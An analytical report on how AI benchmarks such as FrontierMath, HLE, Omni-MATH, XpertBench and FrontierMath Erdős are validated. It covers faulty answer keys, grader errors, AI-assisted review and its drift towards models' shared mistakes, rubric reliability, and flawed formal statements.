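A third of 350 is about 117, so even if every flag was valid, Epoch AI changed or removed about 30 problems beyond those in the May count. Some of these may have had faults too small to count as fatal.

Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1–3. Very hard problems seem harder to repair, perhaps because the corrected version may no longer have an answer that anyone can compute.

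### Why expert reviewers had missed so much

The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors in their sample. FrontierMath had 180 problems in late November 2024. If the early estimate was right and only 5% of those were faulty, about 138 of the 170 problems added later, or more than 80%, would have to be faulty too. The later problems are unlikely to have been that much worse.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary by abvx, mentions lost signs, off-by-one counts, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. It gives no source for these examples, but they fit Epoch AI's description.

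Such slips matter more in FrontierMath, where only the final number counts, than in a research paper, where a reader can usually repair a lost sign and the theorem still holds. If a calculation has 50 steps and the writer has a 1% chance of a slip at each, there is about a 40% chance that the answer is wrong. The rule that answers must be "guessproof" probably made errors more likely, since it favours large numbers reached by long calculations.

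Mathematicians who review a solution tend to check whether the ideas work and may not redo the arithmetic or run the code. Having seen the solution, they may also read the problem statement as the writer meant it rather than as written. The statement of one public FrontierMath problem didn't match what the writer had in mind. Several models correctly solved the problem as written, getting 281,718,171,540, but evidently received no credit because the answer key was for the intended problem.

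### How an AI-assisted review works

A review of this kind typically has five steps:

1. Several models solve each question several times without seeing the key, and a program or another model compares their answers with it.
2. Models also read the question, key and rationale together and look for contradictions or missing conditions.
3. The organisers flag questions on which the models dispute the key or find a fault.
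4. Experts decide whether the fault lies with the key, the wording, the grader or the models, preferably after asking the writer.
5. The writer or an editor corrects the question, or the organisers remove it, and someone checks the new version.

When several models reach the same twelve-digit number and it differs from the answer key, either the key is wrong or the models share a false assumption. A single model's disagreement is much weaker evidence of an error in the key, because models often fail hard questions.

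This saves much work only if the models are good at solving the problems. A model that solves 2% of the sound problems, as the best did in 2024, would dispute the answer key on the other 98%, and experts would have to check almost everything. A model that solves 80% would dispute only about 41 of the 203 problems that Epoch AI left unchanged, along with most of the 147 faulty ones. A benchmark's makers can therefore review it with little work only when models are close to solving it, and by then people have been relying on the uncorrected scores for a year or more.

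### What version 2 did to the scores

Epoch AI reported that all scores rose and the models' rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Three months earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro had set records of 50% and 38% on version 1.

One system's scores on both versions show how much of such a rise can come from the corrections. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system that solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in version 1, or 48%. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. abvx reports that the system scored 75.6% on version 2, or 31 of the 41 remaining problems. Removing seven problems could raise the score to at most 56% (23 of 41). The other eight solutions must come from the corrected problems or from luck in a new attempt.

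Old and new scores therefore aren't directly comparable, because the new set has fewer problems and 135 of those that remain have changed. The organisers can regrade old answers if only the answer key or the grader changed, but if the wording changed they have to run the model again, and its developer may have withdrawn it by then. Epoch AI kept the version 1 results online, which helps readers compare models on the same version.

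### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba checked all 2,500 public HLE questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged separately whether each question, answer and rationale was valid. The team also had several models try each question eight times and compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted a question unchanged only if they had positive grounds to think the question and answer were sound.

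In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable. Each team corrected the question first, then the solution, then the answer, without changing what the question was meant to test. Models could also propose repairs, and internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them. This stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, the fields in which Zhai and colleagues thought they could judge correctness reliably.

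| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Zhai and colleagues sorted the defects into 19 classes:

| Part | Classes | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 5 | Ambiguous wording, false facts, missing information, premises that theory rules out, misleading notation |
| Solution | 10 | Circular reasoning, missing assumptions, contradictory steps, misused theorems, redundant steps |
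| Answer | 4 | Incorrect, incomplete, too vague to verify, errors in notation or units |

Plainly incorrect answers made up most of the answer defects in every field, from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The types of question defect varied more between fields. In computer science, 95% were notation errors, while in physics the most common defect was ambiguous or contradictory wording.

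Only 27% of HLE passed unchanged, but some of the defects in the other 73% don't affect scores. An unnecessary step in the solution, for example, counts as a defect, but graders look only at the answer. A smaller number of questions had changes that could affect scores, and the scores in the previous section give an estimate of their share. A model's gain on the whole benchmark should equal its gain on those questions multiplied by their share of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on those questions, which gives a share of 26%. Four of the other six models give the same figure.

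If the share is also around 26% for questions with images, about 650 of HLE's questions have new wording or a new answer, and roughly 500 of the 1,143 revisions changed only the rationale. The 26% is well above the 15.4% disagreement rate in HLE's own audit, but it includes some notation corrections that didn't change the answer.

Some of the corrections are easy to confirm. One mathematics question asked for a formula for the dimension of a certain space, and the reviewers found that the formula in the answer key failed when they worked out small cases. A database question asked for the minimum cost of combining two tables without storing intermediate results, but the original solution ignored that condition.

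HLE's makers have their own successors, HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond. Anyone choosing between these and HLE-Verified should check how many questions changed in each, which part of each question changed, and who decided. For a rolling benchmark, it also matters which version a score comes from, because every update makes old and new scores hard to compare, as happened once with FrontierMath.

### When the grader is wrong

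The first step of an AI-assisted review compares models' answers with the key, and this comparison can fail too. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues studied this in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026), using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems. A mathematician went through the whole set twice, and the team edited 647 problems. They also tagged 247 that an automatic grader can't handle, such as those that ask for a proof or depend on a missing figure. They call the result Omni-MATH-2.

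A good response to a tagged problem can lose a point. On one problem with a missing figure, GPT-5 asked for the figure and was marked wrong. On another, which asked for an estimate, its response would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's rules, but the grader accepted only the exact value. A third problem asked for the smallest positive integer that didn't appear in any problem of a particular contest. Nobody could work this out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 got it right, so it may have seen them in training.

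Ballon and colleagues then graded five models on the untagged problems with two graders: Omni-Judge, which came with the original benchmark, and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini did the grading. The graders differed most on the hardest problems, by 12 points for one model.

The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Excluding disagreements caused by dataset errors, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. Some of these equalities were hard to see. In one case, the answer key gave a sum, which GPT-5 had simplified to *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. The mathematicians used several AI models to help confirm that the two were equal.

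The dataset was at fault in 14 of the 100 cases. A mathematician had already read every problem twice, but had checked only whether the problems were solvable and gradable, not whether the keys were right. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a more general answer that includes this pair. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been instructed to trust the key, while Omni-Judge marked it right.

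A benchmark maker who looks only for wrong answer keys will miss errors made by the grader. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026), an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, attributes 63% of the error cases it examined to the benchmarks. On two of them, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, grader errors were the main cause. Checking graders also takes less work than checking keys, because an expert can compare two expressions without solving the problem.

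### How corrections can drift towards the models

A review that starts from disagreements between the models and the answer key can't find a wrong answer that the models agree with. This can happen when the question's writer and the models all learned the same mistake, as may be the case with HLE's question on opened ampules. Such a review also tends to raise scores, because it finds points that models lost unfairly but not points they gained unfairly.

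Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and change a correct answer key to a wrong one. One FrontierMath writer believes that models fail a Tier 4 problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. The writer had run into the same difficulty in research and found that the truth was more subtle. A review would flag this problem, perhaps with several models giving the same answer and a convincing argument for it. If the writer weren't there to object, a tired reviewer might well accept the models' answer.

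An invented example shows how this affects scores. Suppose 150 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and the models make the same mistake as the writer on 30 of them. The review flags the other 120, which the models answer correctly, along with 40 questions whose keys are right but on which the models share a wrong answer. Experts correct 108 of the 120 wrong keys but are persuaded to change 8 of the 40 right ones.

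| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 150 | 50 |
| Wrong keys that match the models' shared mistakes | 30 | 38 |
| Score of a typical model | 84.0% | 95.6% |
| Score of a perfect solver | 85.0% | 95.0% |

The review removes two-thirds of the errors. But most of the remaining errors mark the models' shared mistakes as correct, and a perfect solver scores lower than a typical model. A later model that stopped making those mistakes would appear worse. This matters little while models score 40%, but a lot when they score 95%.

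A pattern in HLE-Verified could be a sign of such drift. The 26% share calculated above also allows an estimate of how each model did on the questions whose wording and answer stayed the same.

| Model | Changed questions, after correction | Other questions (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 36% |
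| Qwen3-Max | 48% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47% | 33% |
| Grok 4.1 | 43% | 24% |

The best and worst models are 9 points apart on the corrected questions, compared with 24 points on the others. Grok 4.1 does almost twice as well on the corrected questions as on the rest. Corrections that moved the answer keys towards answers most models give would produce scores like these.

A more innocent explanation is that easy questions mostly got through HLE's model filter only if their keys were wrong, so most models get them right once someone corrects the keys. This probably explains much of the pattern, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone. To find out, experts who have seen neither the original nor the corrected key could solve a sample of the changed questions.

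Zhai and colleagues treated models' answers as auxiliary evidence and left the decisions to experts. But their instructions to the models show how much those answers could shape what the experts saw. One model received the question, the answer key, the rationale and other models' earlier responses, and proposed a repair. Another chose the most reliable of up to three candidates, or none.

One of their corrections also shows how hard it can be to tell drift from repair. The question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another decides which parts to accept. It asked what share would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer, exactly 1, is right in theory and is the answer a model would probably give, but an engineer who had measured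 the rate could defend the original. It might have been better to revise the question to specify theory or practice.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct protection against mistakes shared by the models and the answer key is to have experts check some questions on which the two agree. If two experts each spend an hour per question on 100 randomly chosen questions, the check costs $10,000 to $20,000 at FutureHouse's rate of $50 to $100 an hour. It can show whether shared mistakes are common, but it won't find most of them.

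Experts can also solve a flagged question before they see the model's answer. If a model scores 74% on HLE, its answers differ from the key on about 650 questions. Having two experts spend an hour each on every one of those questions would take 1,300 hours and cost $65,000 to $130,000, about a quarter of the cost of having them solve the whole benchmark. For FrontierMath, where a problem can take days, experts may have to read the model's argument first and look for a mistake in it.

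Using models from several developers helps less than one might hope. Models had solved 165 FrontierMath problems by October 2025, and at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch AI compared had solved 140 of them. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group solved, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14. These results show which problems models can solve, not which mistakes they share, but they suggest that a benchmark maker would gain more from giving the reviewing models different tools than from adding another developer's model.

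Ideally, a correction rests on evidence that other experts can check, such as a calculation for small cases. Without such evidence, the organisers can leave a question undecided, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 questions. They reasoned that a faulty question distorts scores, while leaving out a good one only makes the benchmark smaller. But leaving out the undecided questions also narrows the benchmark's coverage. In engineering, the humanities and the social sciences, about two-thirds or more of the questions that had not passed the first stage were left undecided. A benchmark restricted to the 1,811 accepted questions would test those fields much less than HLE did.

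Organisers can measure how easily their experts give in to a model's persuasive but wrong arguments. They could mix in a few questions whose keys are beyond doubt, attach such an argument to each, and count how often the experts change the key. Twenty such questions would add perhaps 20 hours of work per expert. If an expert changes four of the keys, the organisers should have someone else repeat that expert's decisions.

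Finally, the organisers should name the models used in the review, so that readers can check whether those models gained more than others. abvx writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of FrontierMath's errors, but an Anthropic model took first place on version 2. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points from the corrections to HLE, less than four of the other six models did. Neither result suggests that the reviewers favoured a particular company's models, but such comparisons would not reveal a mistake that all the companies' models share.

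## Building benchmarks from rubrics and unsolved problems

A legal memo has no short answer to compare with an answer key, and nobody knows the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem. Benchmark makers can still grade such tasks if experts write a rubric (a list of criteria that a good response meets), a program that checks solutions, or a formal statement of what a model must prove. Someone has to validate the rubric, program or statement, because a mistake in it distorts scores much as a wrong answer key does.

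### How XpertBench selects and grades tasks

One XpertBench task is to compare Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for a credit rating committee, including each company's ratio of new orders to sales in 2023. A panel of ByteDance's own experts kept tasks that were hard for current models and had clear criteria for success, and dropped those that depended on personal preference. Of the initial prompts, 1,346 survived, but *Xpertbench* gives the size of the initial pool as "over 1,000", which doesn't show how many the panel rejected.

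Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each task from the prompt and the writer's reference answer. The task's writer or another expert then developed the draft into checkpoints, each a single requirement that a response either meets or doesn't. Most tasks have 15 to 40 checkpoints, and the average is 17. Experts gave each checkpoint a weight from 1 to 10, and a response's score is the sum of the weights of the checkpoints it meets divided by the sum of all the weights. If a task had only three checkpoints, weighted 10, 6 and 4, a response that missed only the one weighted 6 would score 70%.

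At least one other expert in the field reviewed each rubric and returned faulty checkpoints for revision until none remained. Senior experts also spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. This review is more like reading a rationale than solving a question blind, because a reviewer who sees the criteria first may not notice what they leave out. Drafting with AI adds to this risk, since an expert who starts from a model's list may keep its omissions.

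A faulty checkpoint does less damage than a wrong answer key because it typically affects about 6% of one task's score. But XpertBench has about 23,000 checkpoints, or roughly 17 per task. If 2% of them were faulty, about 29% of tasks would contain at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁷), although the average score would shift by only about two points at most.

### Whether graders agree

For 245 of the tasks, experts graded GPT-5's responses checkpoint by checkpoint and explained each verdict, and senior experts checked their work. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded other models' responses, using the expert-graded response to the same task as an example. The grading doesn't seem to have favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last of the 14 models listed.

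ByteDance tested this grader by comparing its preferences with those of experts. The grader agreed with the experts more often than it contradicted them by 52 percentage points, where random choices would give zero. If there were no ties, it agreed with them 76% of the time. That is enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but probably not to rank the top three models, which scored 66.2%, 64.8% and 64.5%.

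Experts also disagree with one another, so an AI grader shouldn't be held to perfect agreement with them. For *PRBench* (2025), a rubric-based test of professional reasoning, two experts marked the same criteria on responses to 101 tasks. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.589, and OpenAI's o4-mini had an average agreement of 0.603 with the two experts. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three financial analysts with three AI models on 4,052 verdicts about research reports. The analysts agreed with one another 81% of the time and with the models 85% of the time.

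An AI grader can therefore be about as reliable as a second expert, but the experts' disagreements suggest that many criteria are open to interpretation. *FinResearchBench II* used unanimous verdicts from the three models to decide which criteria to keep. This makes grading more consistent but may also remove criteria that require professional judgement.

Graders can disagree widely when a rubric doesn't cover a case. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners used the same rubric to grade the same Thai bar exam answer and gave it 1, 7 and 8 points. They all thought the conclusion was right, but the answer left out a decisive citation, and the rubric didn't specify how much that should matter. Three AI judges gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Their closer agreement doesn't make their scores right, because the rubric doesn't support any particular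 score. Its writers would have to decide how many points to deduct for the omission.

### Whether the rubric is right

Grading can be perfectly consistent even if another competent writer would have produced a very different rubric. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three separate rubrics per coding task, then having 400 code submissions graded five times with each rubric. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric. Rubrics by human experts might vary less, and a benchmark maker could check by having two experts independently write rubrics for a few dozen tasks.

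For *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, two auditors checked whether each sampled task's rubric measured the intended ability and covered the main conditions for success, and whether the grader had access to the evidence it needed. *RubricCraft* (2026) looks for faults by comparing a rubric with several different attempts at the task. In its example, three attempts add the correct totals to a spreadsheet, but one uses formulas that update when the data change and another pastes in fixed numbers. No criterion in the rubric distinguishes them, a gap that a reviewer who read only the rubric could easily miss.

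Expert-written rubrics can also contain factual errors. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics automatically, reports errors in 3 of 45 expert rubrics for finance tasks. One rubric, about the restaurant chain Shake Shack, treated changes in administrative and pre-opening expenses as affecting a measure of profit that excludes both. Three analysts compared the expert and automatic rubrics blind. Two noticed the error, but the third focused on the weights and preferred the faulty rubric. Reviewers should therefore have explicit instructions to recompute the numbers.

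### Unsolved problems that a program can check

FrontierMath: Open Problems tests whether models can produce mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as the Mathieu group M23. A program called a verifier can quickly check a proposed polynomial, although nobody had found a correct one when the benchmark launched. Other problems require a construction for every positive integer, and no program can check every case. The model therefore submits an algorithm, which the verifier runs on integers for which nobody knows a construction. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works for every positive integer.

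Mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviews their importance. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers. A problem in the lowest tier must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Solving a problem in the highest tier would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

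These tiers measure importance, which is easier to judge than difficulty when nobody has a solution. For the 14 problems in the pilot version, contributors estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried each one, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-qualified mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it, with answers ranging from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Epoch AI reports that contributors thought these times might be "no better than noise". The number of past attempts seems the better guide because it at least concerns something that has already happened.

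Some of these judgements proved wrong. The benchmark grew to 50 problems in July 2026, but by mid-September Epoch AI had withdrawn five. It decided that two were not important enough, and one of these already had an AI-generated solution. For a third, it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check. The other two had verifiers that could not reliably recognise correct solutions. One of those two problems, which the launch announcement had used as its example of a breakthrough, was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by letting the string pass through itself once. Epoch AI tests verifiers on easier variants with known solutions, but a verifier that works on those can still fail on the real problem.

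Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that the verifier could accept, either because the object doesn't exist or because it is too large to check. Failing any one problem is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability, and Epoch AI reports which problems have been solved rather than a percentage score for each model.

Even a correct solution can be hard to score. A team working with AI solved the M23 problem in August 2026 but could not clearly separate its own ideas from the AI's. Epoch AI first credited the humans, then in September introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone.

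Epoch AI published the board members' own reservations with the benchmark. Bloom warns that mathematicians have often misjudged how hard a problem was, and that some of these may be solvable by combining brute force with obscure known results. Litt dislikes some of the problems and expects that some verifiers may test for something weaker than intended, so people will still have to review solutions. Romik points out that a verifier could check a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof of it.

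### FrontierMath Erdős

Models can submit general proofs if they write them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean for 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He included a problem only if a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom call this a "very personal and subjective judgement" in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new idea could conceivably solve several of them.

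Scores depend heavily on which problems are selected. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences that Gemini had chosen under instructions to avoid famous problems. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them with a budget of $50 per conjecture. On Bloom's 68 conjectures, with $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. Open problems can therefore still challenge a model that solves nearly all of the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4.

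However, problems that look hard in August may be solved before winter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

A model earns credit for proving a conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. A program called Comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly the given statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. This removes nearly all doubt about the proof, but the scores may understate models' mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

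### When the formal statement is wrong

Comparator can't check whether a Lean statement matches the problem Erdős intended. Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures, a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. At launch, Epoch AI acknowledged that its staff were not Lean experts and that the new statements might contain errors, and said it was looking for more reviewers.

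*Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors had fixed 291 incorrect statements in the library. In 48% of these, the writer had misrepresented the original text, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35% came from subtleties in how Lean represents mathematics. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, but Lean gives each polynomial infinitely many coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Since zero is even, no polynomial could satisfy the definition.

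The original text can also leave an assumption unstated. One problem is whether two sufficiently large sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N* must contain a pair, one number from each set, whose sum is composite. Mathematicians understand that *N* is meant to be large, but the first Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upwards. A model could have disproved this version in one line by setting *N* to 1, because both sets would then contain only the number 1, and their only sum, 2, is prime.

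An audit of 100 statements from the library, mostly solved problems or simple tests, found 14 that didn't match their intended meaning. Seven were still valid problems and at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. On a benchmark that accepts only proofs, every model would simply fail the four impossible statements. FrontierMath Erdős also accepts disproofs, so an accidentally false statement could give a model an easy success.

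At the audit's rates, about five of the 68 conjectures would be weaker than intended or impossible to prove. The number of easy mistakes is probably much lower, because four models failed to resolve any of the conjectures, with up to $300 spent on each one. Subtler mistakes could remain. Bloom has also written informal explanations of GPT-6 Astra's solutions, which gives him a chance to notice if a proof settles a different question from the one Erdős asked.

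### Costs, coverage and remaining errors

| What experts validate | Main costs | Errors likely to remain | Suitable fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Expert checks before release | Correct answers marked wrong | Any field with short, settled answers |
| Rubric | Writing and reviewing many criteria per task, and testing the grader | Missing, vague or badly weighted criteria | Most professional and academic fields |
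| Checking program | Mathematicians' time, and replacing solved problems | Unsolvable problems, rejected solutions and accepted shortcuts | Mathematics that asks for a checkable object or algorithm |
| Formal statement | Selecting and formalising problems, and long model runs | Proofs of something other than the intended problem | Mathematics that Lean's library can express |

Formal statements can be cheap to prepare but expensive to test models on. Epoch AI took most of its Erdős statements from an existing library, but at $300 per conjecture, a full run costs about $20,000. Testing five models therefore costs about $100,000, within the range estimated earlier for GPQA's entire human validation. Rubric-based tests can be much cheaper to run. *ProfBench* (2025), which uses expert rubrics in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, costs about $12 per run with OpenAI's o3 as the grader,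 although experts had to write the criteria first.

Human referees could replace both rubrics and formal proofs, but they would have to review every new model's answers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how First Proof, a project built on unpublished research problems, used thirty referees to review 39 AI submissions on ten problems. With two or three referees per submission, this took between 78 and 117 reviews. The referees could also judge novelty and exposition, which Lean can't check, but few benchmark makers could repeat this process for every model release.

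Some mistakes in these designs are also easier to notice than others. Mathematicians will closely read a claimed solution to a famous open problem, so they should catch a false success quickly. A false failure, such as a model's inability to find an object that doesn't exist, gets much less attention. Rubric errors are even harder to notice, because a missing criterion may only move a score from 62% to 68%, and both scores look plausible.
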